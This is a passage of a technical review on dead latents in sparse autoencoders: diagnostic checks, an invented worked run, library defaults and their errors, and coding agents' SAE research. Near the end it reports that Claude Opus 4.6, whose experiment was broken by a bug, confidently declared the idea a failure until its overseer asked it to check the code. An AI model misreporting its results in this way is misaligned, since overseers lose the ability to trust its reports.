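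The right window depends on the purpose. Simon and colleagues report dead latents over 100,000 held-out examples, and AuxK treats a latent as dead after 256,000. Both windows are long enough to find latents that an offset silences, but too short to tell dead latents from those that rarely fire. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses windows of 10,000 training steps, or 10 to 50 million tokens. It also logs the share of latents silent in each batch, but calls that figure noisy because it often includes rare latents.

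Firing counts also reveal a dictionary that has no dead latents but is mostly useless. In Neel Nanda's replication, for example, a large group of latents rarely fired, and nearly all of them shared one encoder direction. Their decoder columns looked random, and Nanda found no obvious meaning in the texts that activated them. The shared direction did look like a real property of the language model, because a second random seed produced it too.

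Anthropic's February 2024 explanation, that the L1 penalty pushes useless latents down, also accounts for the shared direction. A few of the neurons that the SAE read were weakly active on every token. After the SAE subtracts $b_{\text{pre}}$, each of these neurons contributes a nearly constant value to the encoder's input. Call this constant part $c$. If a latent's decoder column is useless, the residual has on average no component along it, so only the L1 penalty is left in the gradient. On each token where the latent fires, a plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the encoder row by

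$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,\lambda\,(x - b_{\text{pre}})$$

The row drifts toward $-c$ because $c$ is the same for every token, while the rest of $x - b_{\text{pre}}$ varies. The latent then fires less and less often. The direction repeats across seeds because $c$ comes mainly from the language model.

Anthropic found that almost all latents put similar weight on the weakly active, near-constant neurons, but only ordinary latents also have large weights on other neurons. A researcher who finds such a cluster can compute how much of each encoder row's squared length lies on those neurons. When Nanda trained an SAE with its weights held orthogonal to the shared direction, a new cluster formed around a different direction. This fits a steady push from the penalty better than it fits a meaningful concept, so the setting to change is $\lambda$ or its schedule. Anthropic offered this only as a possible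 explanation, though it confirmed some of the implications on larger models.

### Measure deaths at step zero and sort them by type

Running the same tokens through the untrained SAE shows whether the latents were dead before training began. If many were, the likely causes are a mean offset, low-rank activations or faulty initial weights. If almost none were, those causes did not kill the latents at the start, and the main candidates become the learning rate, the sparsity schedule and the revival code.

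The next step is to record each dead latent's largest pre-activation over the sample, at step zero and at the end of training. If this maximum is negative, the latent is always negative on the sample. If it is positive, the latent is outranked in a TopK SAE, or below its threshold in a JumpReLU SAE. An outranked latent is evidence against an offset that pushes every pre-activation below zero, though an offset can still cause outranking by keeping the same few latents in the top $k$ on every input. Neither raising $k$ nor using an AuxK loss with a ReLU will directly help an always-negative latent.

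The average pre-activation of an always-negative latent helps to find the cause:

$$\bar a_i = w_i \cdot (\mu - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_i$$

If the first term is strongly negative, the input bias has not cancelled the mean. If $b_i$ is strongly negative, the sparsity penalty or large optimiser steps probably pushed it down.

In the DNA model Evo1, centring cut the always-negative share from 17% to zero, so the offset was gone. Dead latents at step zero fell only from 96% to 73%, because the low rank of the activations caused the remaining deaths. Without the split, the 73% could have suggested that the centring was incomplete.

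### Plot deaths over time

Plotting the always-negative and outranked latents separately shows large changes that can cancel out in the total. In an SAE that Simon and colleagues trained on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the outranked share fell by 79 percentage points early in training while the always-negative share rose by 76, so the total changed by only 3 points.

The recovery rate also shows this kind of turnover. *Feature Starvation* defines this rate as the fraction of latents dead in one window that fire in the next. If 1,000 latents are dead and 300 of them fire in the next window, the recovery rate is 30%. If the number of dead latents is still 1,000, another 300 must have died. A flat dead count with a recovery rate near zero means the same latents stay dead.

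The shape of the curve also helps:

- Deaths that are high at step zero and stay high point to the activations or the initial weights.
- A gradual rise while $\lambda$ grows or $k$ shrinks points to sparsity pressure.
- A sudden jump usually has a cause at that step, such as a restart from a checkpoint, a new data file or the end of learning-rate warm-up.
- An early spike followed by a slow decline may only mean that the run is too short. On GPT-2, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.6}$, so a dictionary with 16 times as many latents needs about five times as many tokens.

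### Change one setting

The next run should change one setting for which the remaining explanations predict different results, and keep the seed, data order and everything else fixed. If only one explanation predicted the result, the others can be ruled out. Published comparisons are often less controlled. Simon and colleagues, for example, swept the learning rate for every method and reported the run with the lowest reconstruction error, so two of their conditions may differ in learning rate as well as method.

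L0 has to stay comparable too. In JumpReLU SAEs with a target L0 of 64, centring reduced dead latents on the vision model DINOv2-L from 62.8% to zero. It also brought them to zero on Evo1 and AlphaFold3, but that was because those SAEs were no longer sparse, with a final L0 above 640.

*SynthSAEBench* trains SAEs with 4,096 latents on artificial activations built from 16,384 known concepts, of which 34 are active on average. With L0 set to 15, more latents were dead in the BatchTopK SAEs, and especially in the Matryoshka SAEs. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first 128 latents have to reconstruct the input on their own, and so do the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096.

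Some of these "dead" latents still fired now and then, but they are unlikely to be healthy detectors of rare concepts. The benchmark's rarest concepts are designed to occur about once in 2,000 samples, so a latent that tracked one of them would fire about 500 times in the counting window of one million samples. A latent that never fires in that window is not tracking one of these concepts. There is also no shortage of concepts to learn, since the benchmark has four times as many concepts as latents. The explanation given with the benchmark, that training settled into a poor solution, is more plausible. This calculation is impossible on a real language model, because nobody knows how often the true concepts occur.

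Other SAEs trained on the same data, including L1 SAEs whose penalty rose gradually, had no dead latents, so the data alone can't explain them. The auxiliary loss was also at least partly responsible for the Matryoshka SAEs' worse scores at low L0, which had looked like a weakness of the nested design.

Standard AuxK trains every dead latent on the residual of the full SAE. Suppose the first 128 latents reconstruct 4 units of an input of length 10, and the full SAE reconstructs 9. A dead latent among the first 128 should help with the missing 6 units, but AuxK trains it only on the last 1. The modified loss uses the residual of each nested SAE instead. For the SAE made of the first $m$ latents,

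$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux},m} = s_m\,\big\|(x - \hat{x}_m) - \hat{e}_m\big\|_2^2, \qquad s_m = \min\!\left(\frac{|D_m|}{k_{\text{aux}}},\,1\right)$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. $D_m$ is the set of dead latents that belong to this SAE but not to the next smaller one. $\hat{e}_m$ is the output of the latents in $D_m$ with the largest pre-activations, up to $k_{\text{aux}}$ of them. The factor $s_m$ weakens the loss when few latents are dead.

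Changing only this loss reduced dead latents and improved the match between latents and true concepts, especially at low L0. Some latents still died, so the mismatched residual was one of several causes. A researcher who compared only the architectures would have attributed the dead latents to the nesting.

### Repeat with new seeds

Repeating a run with new seeds shows whether a difference is larger than chance. In *Explanations that Transfer*, SAEs trained on BGE embeddings had an average of 36 dead latents at $k = 128$ and 30 at $k = 256$. The 95% interval for the second figure was ±21 over three seeds, so the drop could be chance. On Gemini embeddings, the number of dead latents roughly halved between $k = 64$ and $k = 128$, a drop far larger than the intervals of about ±150. Changing both the initial weights and the data order is best, because a result that has been repeated only with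 new initial weights may still depend on the data order.

Comparing runs with different seeds can also test which problems dead latents cause. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m, using three seeds each for $k = 64$, 128 and 256. All the runs used transpose initialisation and AuxK. They counted a latent as stable if both other seeds had a latent whose decoder column pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

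After a billion tokens, stability had collapsed at $k = 256$. At that setting 69.3% of latents were dead, compared with 1.4% at $k = 128$ and 0.17% at $k = 64$. The obvious reading is that dead latents never learned a direction and so had nothing to match in the other seeds. Lim and colleagues tested this by looking only at live latents, which they define as those that fire at least 100 times in 1.31 million held-out tokens:

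| $k$ | Live latents | Stable, as a share of all latents | Stable, as a share of live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% | about 66% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% | about 62% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% | about 16% |

The last column is the third divided by the second, which assumes that every stable latent is live. Even the live latents were mostly unstable at $k = 256$, so dead latents cannot be the whole explanation. Lim and colleagues also ruled out near-duplicate latents as the explanation, and the gap remained large after they recalibrated the threshold for each $k$.

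Between $k = 128$ and $k = 256$, the stable share of the dictionary fell by a factor of about 16. The live share fell by a factor of 4.2 and the stable share of live latents fell by a factor of 3.9, so deaths account for about half of the drop on a log scale.

It is also unclear why so many latents died. A larger $k$ usually keeps more latents alive, as it did on the BGE and Gemini embeddings. Each batch of 32,768 tokens had about 1,000 places in the top $k$ per latent, so a shortage of places does not explain the deaths.

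Both problems may arise because $k = 256$ is half of Pythia-70m's 512 dimensions. If about 2,500 latents are live and 256 fire on each token, each live latent fires on about 10% of tokens on average, compared with 0.8% at $k = 64$. Gao and colleagues also saw latents become dense as L0 approached the width of the model. With so many latents active, many different dictionaries can probably reconstruct the input about equally well, so different seeds can easily produce different dictionaries. The live latents may also leave too small a residual for AuxK to train the dead ones.

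The learning rate of $10^{-3}$ may also contribute. It was the same in every run, so it cannot explain the difference on its own, but it may do more damage at $k = 256$. Two more runs at $k = 256$ would help separate these explanations. One would use a lower learning rate on Pythia-70m, and the other would keep the learning rate and use Pythia-410m, which has 1,024 dimensions. Lim and colleagues trained on Pythia-410m only at $k = 64$.

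### A worked diagnosis of an invented run

The following run and all its results are invented. A researcher trains a TopK SAE with 32,768 latents and $k = 32$ on centred activations from a language model. Training lasts 50,000 steps with 4,096 tokens per batch, or about 205 million tokens. The AuxK loss selects up to 512 dead latents per token and treats a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without firing. At the end, 45% of latents are dead. The first three checks give these readings:

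| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Dead over 1 million, 3 million and 10 million held-out tokens | 48%, 46%, 45% |
| Dead at step zero | 3% |
| Types of dead latent at the end | 40 points outranked, 5 points always negative |
| Deaths over time | rise until step 15,000, then flat |
| Recovery rate between windows of 10 million tokens | under 1% |

The count barely changes as the window grows, so most of these latents are not merely rare. The low death rate at step zero argues against a mean offset and low rank. Three explanations remain:

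- $k$ is too small. Each batch has 131,072 places, or four per latent, and established latents may fill most of them.
- The learning rate is too high. Large steps tend to push latents below zero, so this explains the 5 points of always-negative latents better than the other 40.
- The AuxK code has a bug and never trains the dead latents.

The researcher suspects that $k$ is too small and doubles it to 64. The share of dead latents falls to 25%. This result doesn't show whether a small $k$ or a bug in AuxK caused the dead latents, because a larger $k$ lets more latents fire on each input, which would help whether or not AuxK works.

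The recovery rate is more informative. AuxK should raise the pre-activations of outranked latents until some of them fire again, at least briefly. If a small $k$ were the only problem, latents would keep reviving and then dropping out of the top $k$ again, but here almost none revive.

A gradient test shows in seconds whether the AuxK code works. The researcher loads the final checkpoint of the $k = 32$ run, including the counters that record how long each latent has been silent. New counters would start at zero, so AuxK would correctly select nothing. The researcher then runs one batch and inspects the gradients of the outranked latents' encoder rows. The main loss gives these latents no gradient, so any gradient must come from AuxK. If the code works, the dead latents that AuxK selects should have nonzero gradients, whatever the learning rate or $k$. The gradient is also better evidence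 than the loss, because a bug can improve the loss, as one did with Anthropic's ghost gradients.

In this run, every dead latent has a gradient of exactly zero. When the researcher sets one outranked latent's counter to 20 million by hand, that latent gets a gradient, so the loss works and the counter is wrong. The code adds 1 to the counter at each step instead of 4,096, the number of tokens in the batch. After 50,000 steps no counter can exceed 50,000, so no latent reaches the limit of 10 million.

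The researcher corrects the counter, returns to $k = 32$ and trains again with the original seed. This time 7% of latents are dead, and two new seeds give 6% and 8%. In all three runs, about 5% of latents have pre-activations that are always negative. AuxK gives those latents no gradient because of its ReLU, so the next setting to change is the learning rate.

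## How the remedies became library defaults

In the invented run, the researcher's own code mistakenly counted silent steps instead of tokens. Most people who train an SAE use a library rather than write that counter themselves. The library's developers have already decided how to count dead latents, how to initialize the weights and which schedules to apply. They took most of these decisions from lab notes and paper appendices, but left out the conditions attached to some and introduced mistakes into others.

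### From lab notes to code

Early libraries copied the 2023 recipe of Bricken and colleagues. AI Safety Foundation's *Sparse Autoencoder* used it as the default and included a resampler for dead neurons. Sam Marks and Aaron Mueller released another library, dictionary_learning, and a set of SAEs for Pythia-70m in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*. The post first reported reconstruction errors that were much too high, which they later corrected. Before the correction, a newcomer whose SAE matched the published figures could have mistaken a poor run for a good one.

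An outside contributor later added ghost gradients to dictionary_learning. The library has a separate trainer for each of five designs (standard, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU), according to its entry in SourcePulse, a software directory. Users who pick a trainer therefore also pick the remedies its developers built into it.

EleutherAI's *sparsify* (2024) follows Gao and colleagues in training TopK SAEs. At first, it apparently lacked the AuxK loss that they relied on to limit dead latents. FAR AI, a safety research non-profit, keeps a copy of the library with its old to-do list, which includes AuxK as a high-priority item that the developers have since ticked off.

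SAELens, a library for training and sharing SAEs, also had ghost gradients early on. A changelog collected by Safety CLI lists a fix to the squared error in that code. An older edition of SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* already switched the method off in its example run, with the comment "we don't use ghost grads anymore" but no reason. The reasons were in Anthropic's notes of February and March 2024 and in Google DeepMind's tests. A user who read only the code would not have learned that a modified version of ghost gradients had done about as well as resampling.

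Researchers are also more likely to try a recipe that comes with code. Anthropic published its JumpReLU recipe, including the pre-activation loss, in January 2025 without sample code or benchmarks. According to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post from later that year, most researchers ignored the recipe, partly because BatchTopK was much easier to train. SAELens has since added the recipe as an option.

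### What version 6 of SAELens removed

The migration notes for version 6 of SAELens confirm that the release dropped ghost gradients. It also removed three choices that affect dead latents:

- The input bias now always starts at zero.
- The decoder always starts from the heuristic in Anthropic's April 2024 recipe.
- The L1 penalty always weights each activation by the length of its decoder column, so the option to hold columns at a fixed length is gone.

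The maintainers explain that so many options confused new users, and that best practice had changed quickly enough to leave many of them obsolete.

chanind (2025), in *Refactor arch configs*, had proposed most of these deletions on 30 April 2025, more than a year after Anthropic withdrew its support for ghost gradients. The draft would have started the decoder columns at unit length, whereas the April 2024 recipe suggests 0.1. With 131,072 latents and 4,096 dimensions, an untrained SAE with unit-length columns returns about 16 times its input, compared with 0.16 times at a length of 0.1. Anyone who used the draft as a guide to the released code would therefore start from a very different SAE.

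Claims about the recipe also became more confident as it moved into software. chanind calls any alternative to the weighted penalty "basically always wrong", and the migration notes call the weighting "always the right thing to do". Anthropic never published a run that isolated the weighting's effect, so the evidence doesn't justify "always", though the weighting may well be the right default.

The equivalent for TopK came later. In 2024, *Llama Scope* weighted activations by column length before choosing the top $k$. SAELens (2025) added this to its TopK training in version 6.14.0, in October 2025.

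### Current defaults in SAELens and OpenMOSS

In dictionary_learning, the trainer determines most of the recipe, and sparsify uses TopK. SAELens and OpenMOSS's library, llamascopium, leave more choices to the user, so their defaults matter more. The SAELens column below describes version 6 and is based on the migration notes and the April 2026 edition of SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*. The llamascopium column combines OpenMOSS's *Training*, OpenMOSS's *Sparse Dictionary Models* and the project's configuration reference, all undated.

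| Setting | SAELens, version 6 | OpenMOSS, llamascopium |
|---|---|---|
| Activation rule | user chooses; BatchTopK or JumpReLU recommended | ReLU |
| $k$, if the rule needs one | 100 | 50 |
| Decoder | April 2024 heuristic | each weight uniform between −1 and 1 |
| Encoder | transpose of the decoder | transpose of the decoder |
| Input or decoder bias | zero | zero |
| Auxiliary loss | pre-activation loss off | AuxK and pre-activation loss off |
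| Schedules | constant learning rate; penalty ramp only if set | penalty rises over the first 10% of steps; $k$ fixed |
| JumpReLU window $\varepsilon$ | 0.05 | 2.0 |

OpenMOSS's starting weights are the most surprising entry. In $d$ dimensions, weights drawn between −1 and 1 give columns a length of about $\sqrt{d/3}$. Putting that length into the earlier formula for an untrained SAE with $n$ latents gives

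$$\hat{x} \approx \frac{n}{2d}\cdot\frac{d}{3}\,x = \frac{n}{6}\,x$$

With 6,144 latents, the size in OpenMOSS's introductory example, the first reconstruction would be about 1,000 times as large as the input. The residual would then point away from the input, so the gradient would push down the activation of any latent that fired. Transpose initialisation is normally useful because the gradient pushes these activations up.

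This example comes from OpenMOSS's guide *Train Sparse Autoencoders*, which avoids the problem by turning on a search for the best column length. The search tries 50 lengths from 0.1 to 5, then 20 more around the best of those, and keeps the one with the lowest initial reconstruction error. The simple formula predicts a best length of 0.5 for this example. The guide recommends the search, but it is off by default, so a user who builds a configuration from the reference page alone gets the oversized weights.

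The guide also explains that the library no longer supports resampling or ghost gradients because its developers consider dead latents largely solved by modern initialisation and sparsity losses. That is reasonable for many language-model layers. But in *Size Doesn't Matter*, most latents died in the Qwen3-8B runs without an auxiliary loss, and OpenMOSS's own documentation calls dead latents a prevalent problem on attention outputs. The library still supports AuxK, but users have to switch it on, and it has no effect with the default ReLU.

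OpenMOSS correctly implements two details that are easy to get wrong. First, its dead-latent counter adds the number of valid tokens in each batch, which avoids the bug in the invented run. AuxK's default window is 10 million tokens regardless of batch size, whereas the older SAELens example set a window of 1,000 steps, or 4.1 million tokens at its batch size of 4,096. Second, OpenMOSS writes the pre-activation loss with an explicit pre-activation, where Anthropic's formula had the symbol for the activation.

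SAELens's tutorial raises the L1 penalty over the first 5% of steps and lowers the learning rate over the last 20%, as Anthropic did in April 2024. The default configuration does neither. Users who skip the tutorial therefore miss the gradual increase in the penalty, which the documentation recommends for avoiding dead latents.

### A wrong term in ghost gradients

*A note on ghost grads* reports that a couple of independent implementations mistakenly added the input bias to the dead latents' combined output $g$. The weather study's formula for AuxK contains the same error. The mistake is easy to make because an ordinary reconstruction does include the bias.

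In the earlier example, the residual was $(4, 0)$ and the dead latents' output was $(0.37, 0.37)$. With a bias of $(0, 10)$, the faulty sum is $(0.37, 10.37)$. Scaled to half the residual's length, it becomes $(0.07, 2.00)$, which is almost entirely bias. The gradient for the useful latent's pre-activation shrinks from −13.5 to −0.46.

Adam would compensate for much of the lost size, but not for the change in direction. A dead latent's decoder column moves against $s(g + b_{\text{pre}}) - e$, where $s$ is the scale factor. Much of the effect of the residual $e$ averages out because its direction varies between inputs, while the bias has the same direction on every input. Training therefore keeps turning the dead latents' columns away from the bias, regardless of what the live latents have failed to reconstruct.

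A quick test on a new SAE would not catch this, because the correct and faulty versions behave identically until the bias moves away from zero. Mean-centring would expose the fault at the first step, and a researcher might then blame the centring for bad results caused by the ghost-gradient code. A reliable test sets the bias to a large arbitrary vector and checks that the dead latents' target is still the residual.

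### Misprints and ambiguous symbols

Anthropic's January 2025 recipe draws each decoder weight from a uniform range. An earlier version of the page gave the range as $\pm 1/n$, and the correction changed it to $\pm 1/\sqrt{n}$. (Anthropic's $n$ is the width of the model, written $d$ elsewhere in these sections.) For a model with 4,096 dimensions:

| | Misprint, $1/n$ | Correct, $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
|---|---|---|
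| Largest possible weight | 0.00024 | 0.0156 |
| Average size of a weight | 0.00012 | 0.0078 |
| Length of a decoder column | 0.009 | 0.58 |

The misprint makes every column 64 times too short. The recipe uses a learning rate of 0.0002 with no warm-up, so Adam's first step moves each weight by about 0.0002. That is more than the size of an average weight under the misprint, so the first step or two could erase the decoder columns' initial random directions. With the correct range, an average weight would need about 40 steps in the same direction to move by its own size. A user who copied the misprint would have no obvious reason to suspect it, because the code would run and the recipe's bias rule would still give every latent its intended firing rate.

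SAELens takes its starting weights from the April 2024 recipe, so the misprint would not have affected them. But the January notes are also ambiguous about the initial JumpReLU threshold. Anthropic defines $t$ as the logarithm of the threshold and starts $t$ at 0.1, which literally means a threshold of $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1. The SAELens example for Anthropic's settings instead sets the threshold itself to 0.1. OpenMOSS's corresponding option takes the logarithm, so a user who enters 0.1 in both libraries gets thresholds that differ by a factor of 11. Anthropic probably meant a threshold of 0.1, though this isn't certain from the notes.

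*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* cites Anthropic's January 2024 note for a loss it calls "Ghost Grad", but its appendix defines that loss as AuxK, with the usual settings. A reader who goes by the name would take the paper's good results as support for ghost gradients instead of AuxK.

The appendix also describes the selected latents as those with "the least activation", while AuxK selects the dead latents with the largest pre-activations. With a ReLU, a literal implementation could pick the latents with the most negative pre-activations, and these would get no gradient. The loss reduced the number of dead latents in the paper's runs, so the code probably selects latents the usual way and only the description is wrong.

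### The uneven use of mean-centring

Bricken and colleagues subtracted a learned bias from the input in 2023, and Gao and colleagues kept that step. Templeton and colleagues left it out of their encoder in 2024. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe also leaves it out, and scales the dataset by a constant without centring it. The recipe sets the encoder biases by firing rate, which cancels a mean offset anyway, but only for people who copy that rule. The SAELens example for Anthropic's settings omits the rule, although it includes the tanh penalty, the pre-activation loss and the full-length penalty ramp.

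In the older SAELens example, subtracting the decoder bias from the input was turned off. The comment beside that setting reads "We won't apply the decoder weights to the input", although the setting controls the decoder bias. Another comment suggests the geometric median as a starting value for the decoder weights, but the geometric median is a single vector, so it can initialise the bias but not the weight matrix. A newcomer could easily have concluded from these comments that neither option was related to centring.

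The version 6 examples for L1 SAEs turn the subtraction on. The maintainers come closest to giving a reason in a passage on Matching Pursuit SAEs, a research design that selects latents one at a time, where they write that they feel centring the inputs is a good idea. In November 2025, Stevens was still telling readers not to worry about subtracting the mean. Simon and colleagues published their explanation of why it matters only in 2026.

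Subtracting a bias that starts at zero does not centre the activations at first. In the SAELens tutorial, the learning rate is $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for 24,000 steps and then falls to zero over 6,000 more, so Adam can move each entry of the bias by roughly 1.35 in total. The tutorial scales its 1,024-dimensional activations to an average length of 32. If one dimension carried nearly all of that length as a constant offset, the bias could reach only about 4% of the offset by the end of the run.

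Version 6 of SAELens removed the option to start the input bias anywhere but zero. The removal matters more because the same release separated SAE training from the language-model code so that people could train SAEs on any kind of model, such as vision models. Some vision and protein models need a nonzero start far more than most language models do. Users can work around the missing option by subtracting a fixed centre from the activations before training and adding it back to the reconstructions.

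OpenMOSS still has an option called "geometric_median", which its SAE documentation recommends, but the published code computes the ordinary average of one batch. The difference hardly matters on most models. On activations like ModernBERT's, however, extreme tokens distort the average, so the option lacks the tolerance of those tokens that someone might choose it for.

A second recommended option sets the encoder biases to the negative of the average pre-activation, according to the reference page, which cancels the shift. The page that recommends the option leaves out "negative", so anyone who reimplemented it from that page would double the shift. With the correct sign, the option centres the encoder's input just as subtracting the average does, so it doesn't solve the ModernBERT problem either.

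### Settings that depend on the scale of the data

Shared defaults let a newcomer train a working SAE in a few hours on one GPU without knowing why the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder. They also make two groups that use the same library less likely to get different results because of an unreported detail. SAELens saves the training settings with each SAE that users upload, and its maintainers advise newcomers to copy the settings of an existing SAE. Their example is an L1 SAE for Gemma 2B, although they label L1 SAEs a legacy design on the same page.

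Copying a setting works only if the data have the same scale. For the JumpReLU window, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used 0.001 with inputs that had a mean squared length of 1. Anthropic scales inputs to an average length of $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 for 4,096 dimensions. If the encoder rows have the same length, pre-activations are 64 times larger, so the equivalent window is 0.064.

SAELens used a JumpReLU bandwidth of 0.001 until version 6, which raised it to 0.05 to make JumpReLU SAEs more responsive during training. If users had been training on inputs of length $\sqrt{d}$, the old bandwidth was far too narrow, and the new one is close to the value expected from rescaling. The SAELens maintainers still find that Google DeepMind's version of the loss works best with at least 2 billion training tokens, but the SAELens tutorial uses only 123 million.

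The window also affects which latents can recover. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 0.1 and its highest pre-activation is 0.05. With SAELens's default, the window runs from 0.075 to 0.125, so the threshold gets no gradient from this latent's inputs. OpenMOSS's default of 2.0, taken from Anthropic's January 2025 notes, gives a window that extends well below zero, so the threshold can still move. Two papers that both report "default JumpReLU settings" may differ in how many latents die, as may SAELens runs from before and after version 6. Papers should give the library version and the full configuration.

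L1 coefficients vary even more. The SAELens example uses 5, while OpenMOSS's default is 0.00008, though these may be closer in effect than they look. In the SAELens setup, with 1,024 dimensions and inputs of length 32, shrinking the inputs to length 1 divides the squared error by 1,024 but the penalty by only 32, so the equivalent coefficient is 5/32, or about 0.16. If the code also averages the squared error over dimensions instead of summing it, the equivalent coefficient falls by another factor of 1,024, to about 0.00015.

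Moving an L1 coefficient between setups without converting it is risky. Nous Research publishes instructions for coding agents that correctly list what SAELens removed in version 6, but they give 0.00005 to 0.0001 as typical L1 coefficients. In SAELens's own example setup, a coefficient of 0.0001 would reduce each activation by only 0.00005, and the resulting SAE would hardly be sparse. It would probably also have very few dead latents, so an agent that checked only for those would miss the problem.

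## What coding agents have done in SAE training and similar research

A coding agent training an SAE relies on what its language model has learned, the code it can read and any instructions a person supplies. For example, Nous Research distributes an instruction file whose advice on dead latents has changed once.

### Packaged instructions

Orchestra Research wrote the file as a "skill", a text that an agent loads when a task calls for it. An earlier edition, *sparse-autoencoder-training*, recommended raising the L1 penalty gradually and turning on ghost gradients when a high share of latents were dead. However, the copy labelled version 1.0.0 requires SAELens 6 or later, which no longer has ghost gradients. An agent that copied the example would probably have got an error message immediately, because several other options in it had also been removed, and outdated advice does less harm when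 the failure is that visible.

Version 1.0.1 of Orchestra Research's *Saelens* drops ghost gradients and calls the gradual penalty "the lever now". But its corrected example also lowers the L1 coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.00008, so an agent that switched to it and saw fewer dead latents couldn't tell which change had helped. The main training example uses a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-4}$, eight times the rate in Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, and a rate that high may itself kill latents. The file sets a target of under 5% dead latents but doesn't give the token window for counting them. It also sets an L0 target of 50 to 200, so an agent that ran the whole checklist should at least notice if the suggested penalty was too weak.

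All of this concerns only a few of the failures that researchers had already documented. The file contains nothing about AuxK, resampling or low-rank activations.

### Claude Opus 4.6 on SynthSAEBench

In March 2026, David Chanin (chanind on GitHub), who co-developed SynthSAEBench, gave an agent a more open task. He asked Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to raise SAE scores on the benchmark and left it running overnight (Chanin, 2026, *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*).

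The benchmark suits an agent because the right answer is known. For each sample, *SynthSAEBench* picks which of 16,384 concepts are present, gives each a strength $c_i$ and adds up their directions $d_i$ in 768 dimensions, plus a small constant vector $b$:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{16384} c_i\,d_i + b$$

About 34 of the strengths are nonzero on average. The concepts have some of the structure of language. Two thirds of them belong to trees in which a specific concept, such as a dog breed, can appear only alongside its more general parent, and concepts with the same parent exclude each other. Some concepts also tend to occur together. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because a language model probably has more concepts than any SAE has latents. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 GPU.

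Two scores measure the latents directly. The first treats each latent as a detector for the concept whose direction it matches best, and averages the F1 scores. The second pairs latents with concepts one to one and averages the absolute cosine similarity between their directions. The best SAE in the original study, a Matryoshka SAE, had an F1 of 0.88 and a directional match of 0.78. Logistic regression classifiers trained on the true labels reached an F1 of 0.97.

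In each round, Claude chose an idea, wrote the code, trained the SAE and wrote a report. Chanin steered it by editing a list of ideas in the task file. F1 was 0.95 by the next morning and reached 0.97 within another day, with occasional input from Chanin. The directional match rose to 0.84. A decoder of the same width that Chanin trained on the true concept activations reached only about 0.87, so Claude had closed roughly two thirds of the gap to that figure.

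Five changes produced the gains:

| Change | Source of the idea |
|---|---|
| Start with a larger $k$ and lower it during training | an option in Chanin's code, which Claude tried unprompted |
| Block gradients between the inner levels of the Matryoshka SAE | an option in Chanin's code, which he also suggested |
| Correct the encoder's first answer once (LISTA) | Claude, from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning |
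| Give slightly more weight to badly reconstructed samples (TERM) | Claude, from a paper on SAEs for rare concepts |
| Sort latents by firing frequency before applying the nested losses | Chanin; Claude wrote the code |

Chanin credits LISTA with an improvement of a few percentage points and calls the effect of TERM very minor. Makhzani and Frey's work and *Llama Scope* had already described lowering $k$, though Chanin learned of *Llama Scope* only from a commenter. Claude adapted its own two ideas, LISTA and TERM, from published methods, but Chanin had not heard of LISTA and doubts he would have thought of using it in an SAE.

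Only the sorting directly concerns dead latents. It puts them last, so they belong only to the full SAE, and standard AuxK therefore trains them on the right residual. The idea came from Chanin and addresses a failure that the benchmark's developers had already documented.

### How the LISTA encoder works

The encoder makes a first selection of latents, measures what they leave over, and uses that residual to adjust the pre-activations $a$ before selecting again:

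$$z^{(0)} = \mathrm{BatchTopK}(a), \qquad r = x - b_{\text{pre}} - W_{\text{dec}}\,z^{(0)}, \qquad z = \mathrm{BatchTopK}(a + \eta\,W_{\text{enc}}\,r)$$

Claude's best setting was one correction with $\eta = 0.3$. Suppose concepts P and Q have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.3, and the input is P alone at strength 10. With a transposed encoder and zero biases, P's latent has a pre-activation of 10 and Q's has 3, although Q is absent. If both are selected, the reconstruction contains 3 units of Q that should not be there. The correction lowers Q's pre-activation to 2.1 and P's only to 9.73, so Q's latent is more likely to lose its place to the latent of a concept that is present.

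SAEs with more than three corrections or a learned $\eta$ explained more variance but matched the true concepts less well. *SynthSAEBench* reports the same pattern for Matching Pursuit SAEs. A more flexible encoder can use accidental overlaps between directions to reduce reconstruction error without learning the concepts.

However, the pseudocode in Chanin's post has an apparent mistake that affects only runs with two or more corrections. At each step, it subtracts the new reconstruction from the previous residual instead of from the input. In the example, a second correction should leave P at 9.62, but the pseudocode lowers it to 6.35. If Claude's actual code has the same bug, the bug accounts for part of the evidence against extra corrections. The higher variance explained suggests that the actual code may not have it, since subtracting the input's main concept twice would probably make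 reconstruction worse. Running two corrections on one known input would show whether it does.

### An experiment that tested nothing

In another round, Claude's code had a bug, so the experiment did not test the idea. Claude still confidently declared that the idea didn't work. It found the mistake and repeated the experiment only after Chanin told it to check whether the code was actually running.

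This result bears most directly on diagnosis. Nobody had planted the fault, and no published recipe described it. Claude was evidently able to find it once someone asked the right question, but had failed to treat a disappointing score as a possible sign of broken code.

The invented run in the section on diagnosis had the same kind of fault, because its AuxK code never selected a latent. An agent would repeat Claude's error if it added AuxK to that run, saw no change in the number of dead latents and concluded that AuxK does not help. A simple control is to give the new setting an absurd value. If the result still doesn't change, the setting probably has no effect on the run. With a fixed seed, a score that matches the baseline to the last digit is an even quicker warning.

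A loop that optimizes a score gives little protection against this error, because an idea that fails due to a bug drops out of the search and the agent has no reason to return to it. Chanin describes only one such case, so we can't estimate how often this happens. He also saw Claude keep building on the first changes that worked, probably because it could read its earlier reports. Claude needed nudging to try something different.

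### Noise and transfer to language models

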